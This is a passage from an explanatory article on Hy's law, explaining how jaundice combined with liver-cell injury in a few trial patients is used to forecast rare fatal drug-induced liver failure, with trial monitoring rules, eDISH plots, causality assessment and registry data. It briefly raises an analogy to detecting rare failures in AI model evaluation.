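# Hy's Law: Predicting Rare Fatal Liver Injury from Laboratory Warning Signs, and Whether AI Evaluation Can Do the Same

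## Why trials miss fatal liver injury, and what blood tests reveal

Hy's law is a rule that drug regulators use to judge, from the blood tests of a few patients in a clinical trial, whether a new medicine will cause fatal liver failure once it is on the market. It applies when a drug injures a patient's liver cells so badly that the patient becomes jaundiced, which means that bilirubin, a yellow breakdown product of red blood cells, builds up in the body. Roughly one in ten such patients dies or needs a liver transplant. If a drug causes a handful of these cases during testing, the rule predicts that fatal injury will occur in wide use at about a tenth of the rate of those cases. The rule is named after Hyman "Hy" Zimmerman, the American liver specialist who made the underlying observation. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned his observation into a working rule.

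People who test AI systems face a similar problem. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in a test of a few thousand, but a widely used model will produce it repeatedly. Whether milder, more frequent misbehaviour could warn of such a failure depends on why Hy's Law works.

### The problem of numbers

For half a century, drug-induced liver injury (DILI) was the most common single reason for withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, according to FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), guidance for companies that run trials. FDA uses "severe DILI" to mean only irreversible liver failure that is fatal or requires a transplant. Most of the withdrawn drugs had caused severe DILI in about 1 in 10,000 users or fewer, but an application for approval typically covers only 1,000 to 3,000 people who took the drug.

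If each of n people independently runs a risk p, the chance that a trial contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a trial of 3,000 people, this is about 26 percent. So if a drug kills one user in 10,000, there is roughly a 74 percent chance that a trial of that size will have no deaths or transplants from liver failure. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 90 percent. A trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case.

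Many of the dangerous drugs kill less often than this. The National Academies' *Biomarkers of Acute Idiosyncratic Hepatocellular Injury in Clinical Trials*, a chapter from a scientific workshop, puts the usual frequency of fatal injury between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 3 percent chance of including a case. The formula also overstates the chance of seeing a case, because it assumes everyone is fully exposed, and many participants do not take the drug long enough to develop the injury.

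An earlier draft, FDA's *Premarketing Evaluation of Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2007), said that even 5,000 to 10,000 subjects would probably not yield a case. That is right for risks well below 1 in 10,000 but too pessimistic at exactly 1 in 10,000, where 10,000 subjects would give a 63 percent chance of at least one case. But few companies run trials of that size, and the harm from missing the injury grows with the number of people who take the drug. If a million people take a drug with a risk of 1 in 10,000, 100 of them would be expected to die or need a transplant.

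### Why animal tests rarely help

Some chemicals, such as chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, poison the liver of anyone who receives a large enough dose. Companies generally discover these in the laboratory and drop them. With the drugs that reach the market and then kill, most people tolerate ordinary doses, but a few develop serious liver injury because of their individual makeup. Doctors call such reactions idiosyncratic.

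The label describes a pattern but explains little. FDA's *Clinical White Paper* (2000), which an agency working group wrote for a conference on liver toxicity, cautioned that a reaction that looks unrelated to dose across a population may still depend on dose in people with an unusual metabolism. In 2009 FDA knew of no genetic or other trait that reliably predicted who would suffer severe DILI. Geneticists have since linked several variants of immune-system genes to liver injury from drugs, which suggests that the immune system causes part of the damage in some patients. One hypothesis is that the liver converts the drug into a reactive by-product, which binds to the liver's own proteins, and immune cells then attack the altered proteins as if they were foreign.

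Laboratory animals are unlikely to have an unusual metabolism or immune response. A companion paper, FDA's *Nonclinical Assessment of Potential Hepatotoxicity in Man* (2000), describes the standard programme, which tests a drug in one rodent species and one non-rodent species, usually dogs or monkeys, at doses above those planned for people. The animals are healthy, and the rodents are much alike. If an injury requires a rare susceptibility, a few groups of rats will probably not include an animal that has it, and a higher dose will not necessarily cause the injury without it. Animals may also break the drug down differently from people, or lack a predisposing factor such as heavy drinking.

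In one survey that the paper summarises, animal studies had revealed 18 of 31 liver toxicities of various kinds that appeared in people. The National Academies chapter also puts the proportion at about half. Animal studies did worse with drugs that caused severe DILI, which, according to FDA, had generally shown no clear liver toxicity in animals. This is partly because compounds that plainly damage animal livers are seldom given to people, so the drugs that unexpectedly injure patients are mostly ones that had passed the animal tests.

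### What the blood tests measure

Trial doctors routinely take blood for four measurements. Two of them, alanine aminotransferase (ALT) and aspartate aminotransferase (AST), are enzymes that leak into the blood when liver cells are damaged. Together they are called aminotransferases, or transaminases in older papers. Because laboratories differ, doctors express results as multiples of the upper limit of normal (ULN), the highest value that the laboratory regards as normal. An ALT of "3 times ULN" is three times that value.

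ALT is the more liver-specific of the two, though damage to muscle, heart or gut can also raise it. Doctors often call these measurements liver function tests. Senior (2006), in *How can 'Hy's law' help the clinician?*, objected to this name because keeping enzymes at a certain level in the blood is not one of the liver's functions, and the level only reflects how fast damaged cells release the enzyme and how fast the body degrades it. A high ALT shows that cells are leaking, but not how much working liver remains.

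Bilirubin comes closer to answering that question. The liver takes bilirubin up from the blood, attaches a sugar acid that makes it more soluble in water, and excretes it into the bile. When its level rises, the liver may be failing at one of its actual jobs. (The time that blood takes to clot gives similar information, because the liver makes the clotting factors.)

But bilirubin also rises when liver cells are largely intact and bile simply cannot drain, as happens when a gallstone blocks the duct. The fourth test, alkaline phosphatase (ALP), helps to tell these situations apart, since ALP rises when bile flow is blocked. Doctors call damage to the cells themselves hepatocellular injury and impaired bile flow cholestasis. Ortega-Alonso, Stephens and colleagues (2016), in *Case Characterization, Clinical Features and Risk Factors in Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, give the usual way of separating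 the two, the R value:

R = (ALT ÷ its ULN) ÷ (ALP ÷ its ULN)

An R of 5 or more indicates mainly hepatocellular injury, an R of 2 or less indicates cholestasis, and values in between indicate a mixed injury. A patient with ALT at 10 times ULN and ALP at 1 times ULN has an R of 10. A patient with ALT at 2 times ULN and ALP at 4 times ULN has an R of 0.5, and that patient's bilirubin is a much weaker indicator of how many liver cells have died.

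The distinction matters because cholestasis caused by a drug usually clears up after the patient stops taking it. But benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, caused a slow cholestatic injury that killed some elderly patients. In *Hy's Law Explained*, a talk to drug-safety specialists, Reuben (2008) argued that doctors had underestimated the danger of cholestasis in general. Hy's law covers hepatocellular injury, which is how most of the notorious drugs did their harm, and leaves out deaths from cholestasis.

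### Tacrine and the trouble with enzymes alone

Raised aminotransferases are common in trials, and almost every drug later found to cause severe liver injury in about 1 in 10,000 patients produces them more often than the comparison treatment does. They are therefore a sensitive warning sign but not a specific one, because a great many harmless drugs cause the same excess.

Tacrine, an early treatment for Alzheimer's disease, is the standard example. FDA reports that it raised aminotransferases in as many as 50 percent of patients. According to the National Academies chapter, about 25 percent of patients had elevations above 3 times ULN, and 2 percent had elevations above 20 times ULN. In *Hepatotoxic effects of tacrine administration in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, Watkins, Zimmerman and colleagues (1994) examined trials of 2,446 patients. Every elevation reversed after the patient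 stopped the drug, and nobody died of liver injury. The investigators gave tacrine again to 145 patients who had stopped because their ALT had passed 3 times ULN, and 127 of them were able to resume long-term treatment.

A trial of that size could easily have missed a rare death, so experience after approval is more persuasive. *Safety of tacrine* (1998) reports that more than 190,000 Americans took the drug in its first two years on the market. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, about 19 of them would have died or needed a liver transplant, yet FDA's 2009 guidance classed tacrine as a drug that does not cause severe DILI. However, LiverTox, a reference work from the US National Institutes of Health, links tacrine to several instances of clinically apparent acute liver injury. Doctors were also monitoring ALT and stopping treatment when it rose, so nobody knows exactly what would have happened if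 those patients had kept taking the drug.

A drug can raise liver enzymes less often than another and still be more likely to cause fatal liver failure. The diabetes drug troglitazone caused fatal liver failure, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2000. In its trials, by Reuben's figures, 1.9 percent of patients had ALT above 3 times ULN, against 0.6 percent on placebo. The rate has reached 3 percent in some trials of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, without any established increase in acute liver failure.

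The usual explanation is that most people's livers adapt to the drug, so enzymes stop leaking and their levels return to normal even if treatment continues. This happens with dangerous drugs too. Isoniazid, a tuberculosis medicine that can cause fatal liver failure, raises aminotransferases in about 20 percent of patients, and most of them recover whether or not they stop taking it. A popular theory holds that severe injury occurs in the few who fail to adapt, though the National Academies chapter calls the supporting data sparse. Either way, a count of enzyme rises includes both people who will adapt and people who will not. A useful warning sign has to appear later in the injury, at a stage that harmless drugs do not cause.

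### Zimmerman's observation and FDA's rule

Zimmerman (1914–1999) worked in US Veterans Administration hospitals for about fifty years and wrote the standard textbook on liver toxicity, first published in 1978. He noticed, from published case reports and the many cases colleagues brought to him, that patients with hepatocellular injury from a drug had a poor outlook once they developed jaundice. Before liver transplantation was available, between 10 and 50 percent of such patients died. Some later writers date the observation to the late 1960s.

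That range mostly reflects differences between drugs, not uncertainty about a single number. Reuben listed the textbook's estimates by drug: about 10 percent for isoniazid and for methyldopa, a blood-pressure drug; 15 percent for iproniazid, an early antidepressant; and 50 percent for the anaesthetic halothane and the gout drug cinchophen. The estimates may also run high, since doctors are more likely to publish a death than a recovery. FDA's 2000 white paper summarized the textbook differently, giving Zimmerman's figure as 10 to 15 percent.

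Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, had repeatedly seen the same combination of findings precede serious harm from different drugs, and he named the observation "Hy's Law". Reuben says Temple coined the name in the 1980s, while Senior places its first public use at a meeting in April 1999, three months before Zimmerman died. Both accounts can be right if people inside the FDA used the phrase first. Zimmerman never called it a law, and Reuben would have preferred "Hy's Hypothesis".

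Zimmerman never specified how high the enzymes or bilirubin had to be, so FDA had to choose thresholds to turn his clinical impression into a rule. It settled on ALT or AST above 3 times ULN together with bilirubin above 2 times ULN. A Hy's law case is a patient who meets both thresholds, shows no sign of bile blockage, and has no other explanation for the injury, such as viral hepatitis.

These thresholds are looser than the description they are based on. A doctor can see jaundice in a patient's eyes at a bilirubin of about 3 milligrams per decilitre, whereas twice the upper limit of normal is about 2. Someone in a closely monitored trial can therefore meet them while less ill than the patients in Zimmerman's case reports, and showing that his mortality figures apply to such a person requires separate evidence.

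### Why jaundice is so ominous

Bilirubin adds so much to the enzyme tests because a healthy liver can excrete far more of it than the body produces. When a drug kills some liver cells, the surviving cells take over their work, and the bilirubin level in the blood hardly changes. Reuben compared this to the kidneys, where blood tests stay close to normal through a long decline and then worsen steeply. By the time hepatocellular injury alone has raised bilirubin above twice the upper limit of normal, the drug has disabled a large part of the liver.

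A patient in that state has little liver function in reserve. The same cells also make clotting factors and do the liver's other work, and the injury may continue for days or weeks after the last dose. Bilirubin typically rises days to weeks after the enzymes do, so it marks a later stage of the same process. Most patients still recover because the surviving cells can regenerate, but in some patients too few cells survive. Tacrine could raise ALT in a quarter of patients and still be fairly safe because the injury rarely progressed to this stage.

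A warning based on ALT and bilirubin may miss some fatal or dangerous drug injuries altogether. Fialuridine, an experimental antiviral, disabled cells' energy production over months and caused several organs to fail, with only modest signs of acute liver injury beforehand. Valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, can cause ammonia to build up and dangerously affect the brain without much rise in aminotransferases such as ALT.

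### A prognosis and a forecast

"Hy's law" refers to two claims. The first is that a patient with jaundice from drug-induced hepatocellular injury has at least a 10 percent chance of dying or needing a transplant. The second is that a drug will cause severe drug-induced liver injury (DILI) at roughly a tenth of the rate at which it produces Hy's law cases. *Emerging Tools to Support DILI Assessment in Clinical Trials* (Amirzadegan, Tesfaldet and colleagues, 2025), written largely by FDA staff, states both, and the FDA still relies on both when it reviews new drugs.

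FDA's white paper of 2000 derived the second claim from the first. If about one in ten Hy's law cases progresses to severe injury, then Hy's law cases must be about ten times as common as severe injuries. In general terms, a Hy's law case is a precursor, a milder and more frequent event on the same causal path as the rare one, and

rate of severe DILI ≈ rate of Hy's law cases × progression fraction

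where the progression fraction is the share of precursor cases that go on to the severe event. This is what rescues the small trial. A drug that kills 1 user in 10,000 should produce a Hy's law case in about 1 user in 1,000, and a trial of 3,000 people, which had a 26 percent chance of containing a death, has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of those (the calculation behind statisticians' "rule of three").

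The derivation's arithmetic is sound, but it depends on assumptions that the prognosis does not need. One is that severe cases pass through the jaundiced stage, which fialuridine shows is not guaranteed. Another is that an average progression fraction applies to a new drug whose own fraction nobody has measured. Zimmerman's estimates differed fivefold between drugs, so the one-in-ten forecast would be too low by a factor of five for a drug that behaved like halothane. The derivation also assumes that the people who later take the drug will resemble the trial participants and be supervised similarly.

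The two claims also rest on different evidence. Doctors can check the prognosis by following jaundiced patients, and in large registries in Spain and Sweden around 10 percent of these patients died or needed a transplant. Checking the forecast requires comparing, for each drug, the number of Hy's law cases in its trials with the number of deaths and transplants after approval. In a single trial, the two claims can seem to conflict. If two participants become jaundiced and both recover after stopping the drug, as the prognosis makes most likely, FDA would still regard the two cases as highly predictive of severe injury in a larger population.

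## Finding and confirming a Hy's law case in a trial

Since two Hy's law cases can be enough to stop a drug's approval, a company needs to find every case and avoid counting patients who became jaundiced for another reason. A case can be missed if liver enzymes rise and fall between clinic visits, and no finding, even from a liver biopsy, proves that a drug caused the injury. FDA's 2009 guidance therefore combines frequent blood tests with a search for other causes. The guidance is not binding, and companies may use another method that meets the legal requirements.

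### From routine tests to close observation

Doctors test each patient's liver before the trial begins so that they can recognise a later change. In early trials, they measure ALT, AST, ALP and bilirubin every 2 to 4 weeks for at least a few months, because the injury often takes weeks to appear and a routine blood test usually reveals it first. If about three months pass without a sign of injury, doctors can test every 2 to 3 months instead. Patients who take a drug for only a few days need a test before treatment and another afterwards, because the injury may begin after the last dose. Anyone who develops nausea, fatigue or other suspicious symptoms should have a test immediately.

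When ALT or AST rises above 3 times ULN, doctors repeat all four tests within 48 to 72 hours. If they wait two weeks, they may wrongly dismiss the original reading as an error when the repeat is normal, and a patient whose injury is getting worse will have taken the drug for another two weeks. Patients who live far from the trial clinic can go to a local laboratory, but the investigators must record that laboratory's normal ranges to calculate multiples of ULN.

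If the second test confirms the rise, or symptoms persist, doctors begin close observation. They repeat the blood tests two or three times a week, ask about alcohol, other medicines, supplements and exposure to chemicals, and test for other liver diseases. Once the results stabilise, or the patient has stopped the drug and feels well, a weekly test is enough. If the clinic cannot observe a patient this closely, FDA advises stopping the drug.

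### When to stop the drug

Stopping treatment as soon as ALT passes 3 times ULN would seem safest, but then nobody would learn whether patients' livers adapt, as they usually did with tacrine. Waiting too long is dangerous because most drug-induced liver injury has no antidote, and stopping the drug is usually the only treatment that might work. FDA recommends that doctors consider stopping in any of four situations:

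- ALT or AST is above 8 times ULN.
- ALT or AST stays above 5 times ULN for more than two weeks.
- ALT or AST is above 3 times ULN, and either bilirubin is above 2 times ULN or the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, is above 1.5.
- ALT or AST is above 3 times ULN, and the patient develops fatigue, nausea, vomiting, pain in the upper right abdomen, fever, rash, or a raised count of eosinophils, white blood cells involved in allergic reactions.

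A patient who meets the enzyme and bilirubin thresholds of Hy's law also meets a threshold for stopping the drug. Patients often meet the other stopping thresholds sooner, so some stop before they can become Hy's law cases. This protects them but complicates forecasts based on the number of cases. As of 2009, no prospective study had tested the stopping thresholds, which FDA based largely on existing practice.

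Even weekly tests do not prevent every serious injury. Fierce Biotech's *FDA cites severe liver injury risk, unclear benefit* reports that the FDA identified six Hy's law cases among 2,700 patients in trials of tolebrutinib, Sanofi's experimental multiple sclerosis drug. One of the six patients died after needing a liver transplant. Sanofi then introduced weekly monitoring. No more patients died or needed a transplant, but at least one more Hy's law case occurred. The FDA rejected the drug in December 2025, partly because it expected severe injuries in wider use even with monitoring.

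After stopping the drug, doctors follow the patient until the tests return to normal or to their starting level. If the injury later recurs without the drug, an underlying liver disease is a more likely cause. Restarting the drug could also provide evidence, but the second reaction may be worse than the first, as happened with halothane. FDA generally advises against restarting in anyone whose ALT or AST has exceeded 5 times ULN. A patient who then tolerates the drug may have adapted to it, so a safe restart does not rule out the drug as the cause of the original injury. Published cases may exaggerate the danger of restarting. According to *IQ DILI Consensus Opinion* (2025), by specialists from industry, universities and regulators, doctors mostly publish the cases in which the injury came back.

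The company must report a potential Hy's law case to FDA promptly, without waiting for doctors to exclude other causes. Virus tests and scans take time, and other participants may be taking the drug meanwhile. Some of the reported cases will turn out to have another cause.

### The guidance in force in 2026

FDA still lists the 2009 guidance as final. The drug centre's February list of planned documents does not include a revision (FDA, 2026, *CDER Guidance Agenda*). The centre added four topics in July, none of them about liver injury (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). On 1 September, FDA published a draft on a related subject, how drugs behave in people whose livers already work poorly (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA drafts guidance on assessing impact of hepatic impairment on drug PK/PD*).

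The European Medicines Agency (EMA) paper *Reflection paper on non-clinical evaluation of drug-induced liver injury (DILI)* (2010) covers studies done before human trials, and the EMA still lists the first version as current. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree common standards, met in June 2026. The Swiss regulator Swissmedic mentions no guideline on liver injury in its account of that meeting, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026).

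The main supplement to FDA's procedure is an international consensus report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2020), which has a section on identifying drug-induced liver injury in trials. *The Impact of COVID-19 and COVID-19 Vaccination on Detection, Assessment, and Management* (2025) addresses COVID-19, which can itself raise liver test results.

### The eDISH plot

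A large trial produces thousands of blood results, and reviewers need a quick way to find the few patients who matter. Since about 2000, drug companies have widely used a scatterplot for this, known as eDISH (evaluation of Drug-Induced Serious Hepatotoxicity). Each participant is one point. Its horizontal position is the patient's highest ALT or AST during treatment, and its vertical position is the highest bilirubin, both as multiples of ULN. A vertical line at 3 and a horizontal line at 2 divide the plot into quadrants, which Amirzadegan and colleagues interpret as follows:

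| Quadrant | Peak ALT or AST | Peak bilirubin | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | Below 3 | 2 or less | Normal or nearly normal |
| Lower right, "Temple's Corollary" | 3 or more | 2 or less | Liver-cell injury without jaundice |
| Upper left | Below 3 | Above 2 | Possible cholestasis |
| Upper right, "Potential Hy's Law" | 3 or more | Above 2 | Candidate for a Hy's law case |

Reviewers compare the drug and placebo groups across the whole plot. A patient in the upper right is more worrying if the drug group also has an excess of patients to the right of the vertical line, as tacrine would have produced. FDA's full definition of a Hy's law signal requires both a jaundiced patient and more people with enzymes above 3 times ULN in the drug group than in the control group. Every drug with Hy's law cases that FDA knew of in 2009 showed this excess. If one patient is in the upper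 right but the two groups otherwise look alike, another cause is more plausible.

Patients in the upper left may also be in danger. In 2026 the FDA reported 76 cases of liver injury linked to avacopan, a drug for inflamed blood vessels, and eight patients died. Of the 60 patients with enough laboratory data to classify the injury, 38 had cholestatic or mixed injury. Seven of the 76 developed a complication in which the liver loses its small bile ducts, and three of those seven died.

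Reviewers also need ALP values and the timing of each peak, but the plot omits ALP and combines peaks that may have occurred months apart. A patient with a brief enzyme rise in March and a gallstone in September can appear in the upper-right quadrant without having had a Hy's law injury. Reviewers therefore open the full record behind each point in that quadrant, ideally by clicking on the point.

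### A worked example

Suppose a 52-year-old woman with normal liver tests joins a trial of a new arthritis drug, and her doctors test her every four weeks. The table gives some of her results as multiples of ULN, with the R value for the days when her ALT is high.

| Day | ALT | ALP | Bilirubin | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | |
| 28 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | |
| 56 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
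| 58 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| 65 | 18.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 13.8 |
| 72 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 86 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 120 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | |

On day 56 her ALT is above 3 times ULN, so the doctors call her back within 48 hours. Her R value is 5.5 ÷ 0.8, or 6.9, which indicates mainly hepatocellular injury. She does not yet meet a stopping threshold, because her ALT is below 8 times ULN and has only just risen, her bilirubin is normal, and she feels well. On day 58 her ALT reaches 9.5 times ULN, so she stops the drug.

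The injury continues anyway. By day 65 her bilirubin is 2.9 times ULN, so the company reports her to FDA as a potential Hy's law case. Her bilirubin peaks a week later, two weeks after her last dose. On an eDISH plot she would be at 18 on the horizontal axis and 4.2 on the vertical, well inside the upper right quadrant. But if the company plotted only results up to her last dose, she would be at 9.5 and 1.1, among the patients who had no jaundice.

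The choice of day also matters for R. By day 86 her ALT has fallen faster than her ALP, so an R of 1.8 would wrongly classify the injury as cholestatic. Reviewers therefore calculate R from the first abnormal tests. *Refinement of Hy Law Using the Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network Database* (2024) compared several versions of the rule and found that the initial R value was the most reliable way to identify Hy's law cases.

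### Ruling out other causes

The woman's blood results make her a possible Hy's law case, but reviewers must consider what else could have caused her liver injury before they count her as one.

Viral hepatitis is an obvious possibility, because drug-induced hepatocellular injury can begin exactly like acute hepatitis A or B. Doctors test for hepatitis A, B and C, and for hepatitis E if the patient has recently visited a region where it is common. They also test teenagers and young adults for Epstein-Barr virus. *The contemporary epidemiology, causes, and management of drug-induced liver injury*, a 2026 review, highlights the danger that drugs that alter the immune system can reactivate an old hepatitis B infection. This would matter for many arthritis drugs.

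Gallstones usually raise ALP early, and an ultrasound scan can reveal stones or a blocked duct. Alcoholic hepatitis often raises AST to more than twice ALT, while in viral hepatitis ALT is usually higher. A sudden fall in blood pressure or heart failure can deprive the liver of oxygen and raise AST and ALT above 10,000 units per litre, so doctors check for a recent episode of either.

Other drugs are harder to exclude because doctors rely partly on what patients remember and are willing to admit. Trial participants may not mention a medicine that the trial forbids, and many would not think to mention a herbal supplement or paracetamol (acetaminophen), which is toxic to the liver in overdose. Doctors have to ask about these specifically. The 2026 review recommends asking about the previous three months, including single doses such as an antibiotic given during a procedure.

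Bilirubin can also rise when the liver is healthy. In Gilbert syndrome, a common and harmless inherited condition, the liver is slow to attach the sugar acid to bilirubin. The HIV drugs atazanavir and indinavir interfere with the same step. If someone with Gilbert syndrome has a temporary enzyme rise, the results can look like a Hy's law case even though the liver has lost very little capacity. Doctors can check by measuring direct bilirubin, roughly the portion that has the sugar acid attached. In Gilbert syndrome, most of the excess is the other, indirect form, whereas a badly injured liver also lets direct bilirubin build up in the blood. Rapid destruction of red blood cells also raises indirect bilirubin. Amirzadegan and colleagues thought this might explain some of the jaundice in one trial they analysed, because the drug was known to destroy red cells.

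Suppose the woman's virus tests are negative, her scan is normal, she drinks little, and she has taken no other medicines or supplements. Her bilirubin was normal before treatment, and much of the later excess is direct bilirubin. Reviewers would count her as a Hy's law case. Her full recovery by day 120 does not change this, since most Hy's law patients recover.

### Where expert judgement enters

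In a variation of this case, the woman took amoxicillin-clavulanate, a common antibiotic, for a chest infection and finished the week-long course on day 44. In *HLA Alleles Influence the Clinical Signature of Amoxicillin-Clavulanate Hepatotoxicity*, Stephens, López-Nevot and colleagues (2013) studied 75 Spanish patients with liver injury from this antibiotic, and 43 of them became ill only after finishing it. Her gap of 12 days would not be unusual. Her hepatocellular injury points towards the trial drug, because the antibiotic more often causes cholestatic or mixed injury, but 28 of the 75 patients had hepatocellular injury too.

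No routine blood test can establish whether the trial drug caused the liver injury. One specialist might call the drug the probable cause and another only a possible one. In a trial with two candidate cases, such a disagreement over one of them could reduce the number of confirmed cases from two to one.

FDA asks companies for a written account of each case, including the timing of every dose and test result, the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and the treating doctor's opinion. FDA reviewers or outside specialists may also examine biopsy slides. Expert committees remain the standard way to decide whether a drug caused the injury, according to *Overview of Causality Assessment for Drug-Induced Liver Injury (DILI) in Clinical Trials*.

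Researchers have used scoring systems to try to make these decisions more consistent. The best known is RUCAM, also called the CIOMS scale, which gives points for features such as the timing of the injury and recovery after stopping the drug. *A revised electronic version of RUCAM* describes a computerised successor, RECAM. Its developers compared both systems with expert opinion in 194 cases from American and Spanish registries. Both had an area under the curve of 0.89 for identifying injuries that experts considered at least probably due to the drug. This means that a randomly chosen case that experts accepted would score higher than a randomly chosen case they did not accept about 89 percent of the time.

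The agreement is good, but it cannot show that the scores are more accurate than the experts, because the experts' opinions served as the correct answers. RECAM also gives points according to how strongly LiverTox links a drug to liver injury. A new drug has no such record, so this part of the score helps little in the trials where Hy's law matters most.

### How the definition changes the count

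Even if experts agree about the cause, they can count different numbers of Hy's law cases because they define hepatocellular injury differently. FDA's definition rules out a substantial rise in ALP, but "substantial" is open to interpretation. FDA suggests listing patients with ALP below 2 times ULN as possible cases. Many researchers instead require an R value of 5 or more.

These rules can give different results for the same patient. A patient with ALT at 4 times ULN and ALP at 1.5 times ULN would be on FDA's list, even though an R of 2.7 indicates mixed injury. The list would leave out a patient with ALT at 20 times ULN and ALP at 3 times ULN, whose R of 6.7 indicates hepatocellular injury.

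Stephens and colleagues tried several definitions on their 75 patients while looking for immune-system genes linked to severe injury. All the definitions below also require bilirubin above 2 times ULN. The last column is calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Definition of hepatocellular injury | Patients who qualify | Of these, cholestatic or mixed by R value | Hepatocellular by R value |
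|---|---|---|---|
| ALT above 3 times ULN | 47 | 28 | 19 |
| ALT at least 5 times ULN | 37 | 18 | 19 |
| ALT at least 10 times ULN | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| R of 5 or more | 19 | 0 | 19 |

With the ALT threshold of 3 and no limit on ALP, 60 percent of the apparent cases had cholestatic or mixed injury. Raising the threshold to 5 removed ten of these without losing any hepatocellular cases. A threshold of 10 identified as many patients as the R value did, but five of them had cholestatic or mixed injury, and it missed five patients with hepatocellular injury. The ALP limit in FDA's suggested list would also have excluded three of the 19 patients with an R of 5 or more.

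If one-tenth of patients died or needed a transplant, that would be nearly five of the 47 but only about two of the 19. Two of the 75 patients developed fulminant liver failure, too few to show which definition predicts better. The choice of definition also matters more for amoxicillin-clavulanate than for a drug that causes almost entirely hepatocellular injury. With such a drug, ALP would usually stay low, so the definitions would select mostly the same people.

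### Patients whose liver tests are already abnormal

All these definitions assume that the patient began with normal or nearly normal liver test results, but many patients do not, especially in trials of treatments for liver disease. Fatty liver disease is also common enough that trials of treatments for diabetes or high blood pressure may need to include people with raised liver enzymes.

FDA's draft guidance recommended including people with existing liver disease in at least the late-stage trials, and companies asked for more clarity about how to do so, according to Pink Sheet's *Liver injury draft guidance update* (2008). In the final version, FDA saw no well-established reason to exclude people simply for abnormal liver tests, except perhaps to avoid confusing the existing disease with an effect of the drug. It wanted some late-stage trials to include patients with stable liver disease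 if doctors were likely to prescribe them the drug, but warned that Hy's law findings might predict severe injury differently in these patients.

A patient whose bilirubin was already 3 times ULN before treatment will be above the horizontal line on an eDISH plot whatever the drug does, and may even have improved. Amirzadegan and colleagues examined a trial of 92 people with severe chronic liver disease in which 13 of the 46 assigned to placebo and 17 of the 46 assigned to the drug were in the Hy's law quadrant before their first dose. Finding these patients in the same quadrant during treatment would not be evidence of new injury.

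One remedy is to plot each result as a multiple of the patient's own starting value, as mDISH does, but this hides how ill the patient is. If one patient's ALT rises from 20 to 100 units per litre and another's from 200 to 1,000, both appear at the same horizontal position because both have risen fivefold, though the second injury is far more alarming. CIOMS suggested viewing mDISH and eDISH side by side. Amirzadegan and colleagues objected that reviewers still couldn't efficiently sort patients by severity or decide which records to examine first.

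A method proposed in 2025 assigns each patient to an eDISH quadrant before treatment and again based on their peak results during treatment. A Sankey diagram then shows how patients moved between quadrants, with thicker bands representing more people. In the trial of 92 people, 13 patients on the drug and 15 on placebo moved to a worse quadrant, so the drug did not appear to cause extra injury. In another trial, of 1,019 people with a different chronic liver disease, many patients on the drug improved, but several made moves to worse quadrants that no placebo patient made, and reviewers would need to investigate those cases.

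The diagram groups patients, so it does not identify the most urgent individuals. To find them, the team used a composite plot of the patients who ended up in one quadrant. It positions each patient by how far their values rose from their own starting values and uses colour to show the quadrant where they began. In the larger trial, five patients reached the Hy's law quadrant. Four had started with normal or nearly normal test results and one with raised enzymes but no jaundice, so all five had worsened.

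If a trial excludes people who are already jaundiced, a single modified waterfall plot may be enough. It orders patients by their starting ALT and draws a bar up or down from that value to show each patient's largest change during treatment, with a different colour for new jaundice. The plot shows both improvement and injury, but reviewers may miss a patient whose ALT falls a long way and then rises by a smaller amount, because the bar shows only the larger change. The team plans a version that plots only increases.

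The Sankey diagram can also miss deterioration in patients who start in the Hy's law quadrant, since they can become much worse without changing category. The team has tested these methods on only two trials, and none of the plots covers cholestatic injury. More importantly, nobody has established what proportion of patients with a given chronic liver disease die after a particular worsening in their tests. Reviewers can use the new plots to decide which records to examine but cannot apply the one-in-ten ratio to the patients they find.

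## How often jaundice with liver-cell injury proves fatal

The one-in-ten ratio goes back to Zimmerman's case reports, from which he gave a range of 10 to 50 percent. Since then, doctors in several countries have followed patients with DILI until they recovered, died or received a transplant. Researchers can use these records to test the ratio directly by counting how many of the patients who meet the rule die or need a transplant. The share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome is the rule's positive predictive value, called the progression fraction when the outcome is death or transplant.

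These studies also report sensitivity, the share of patients with the bad outcome whom the rule flagged, and specificity, the share of patients without that outcome whom it did not flag.

### The two registries FDA relied on

FDA drew on two collections of cases published in 2005. One, by Björnsson and Olsson, used reports sent to Sweden's national drug-safety authority over about three decades. Of 784 patients whose bilirubin was at least 2 times ULN, 72 (9 percent) died of liver failure or received a transplant (summarised in Lo Re, 2024, *Clinical Prediction of Hepatotoxicity & Comparative Hepatic Safety of Medications*). The investigators selected patients by bilirubin and not by the pattern of injury, so this is not a pure test of Hy's law. Like Zimmerman's case reports, the Swedish reports may overrepresent deaths.

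The measured risk depends greatly on which patients are counted. *Natural History of Idiosyncratic Drug‐Induced Liver Injury and Prognostic Models* (Devarbhavi and Andrade, 2025) lists a broader set of 4,687 Swedish reports, with and without jaundice, in which only 2.2 percent of patients developed acute liver failure.

In the Spanish registry, by contrast, hospital specialists enrol patients as they fall ill, test them for viral hepatitis, scan them for other causes, and follow them, if possible, until their liver tests return to normal. The registry leaves out paracetamol poisoning. Andrade and colleagues analysed about 450 cases from its first decade. Among patients who arrived with both raised aminotransferases and jaundice, 12 percent died or needed a transplant.

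Studies in two countries therefore found figures close to 10 percent, despite using different methods. But both mostly covered people ill enough for a doctor to report them or refer them to a specialist.

### Which patients count

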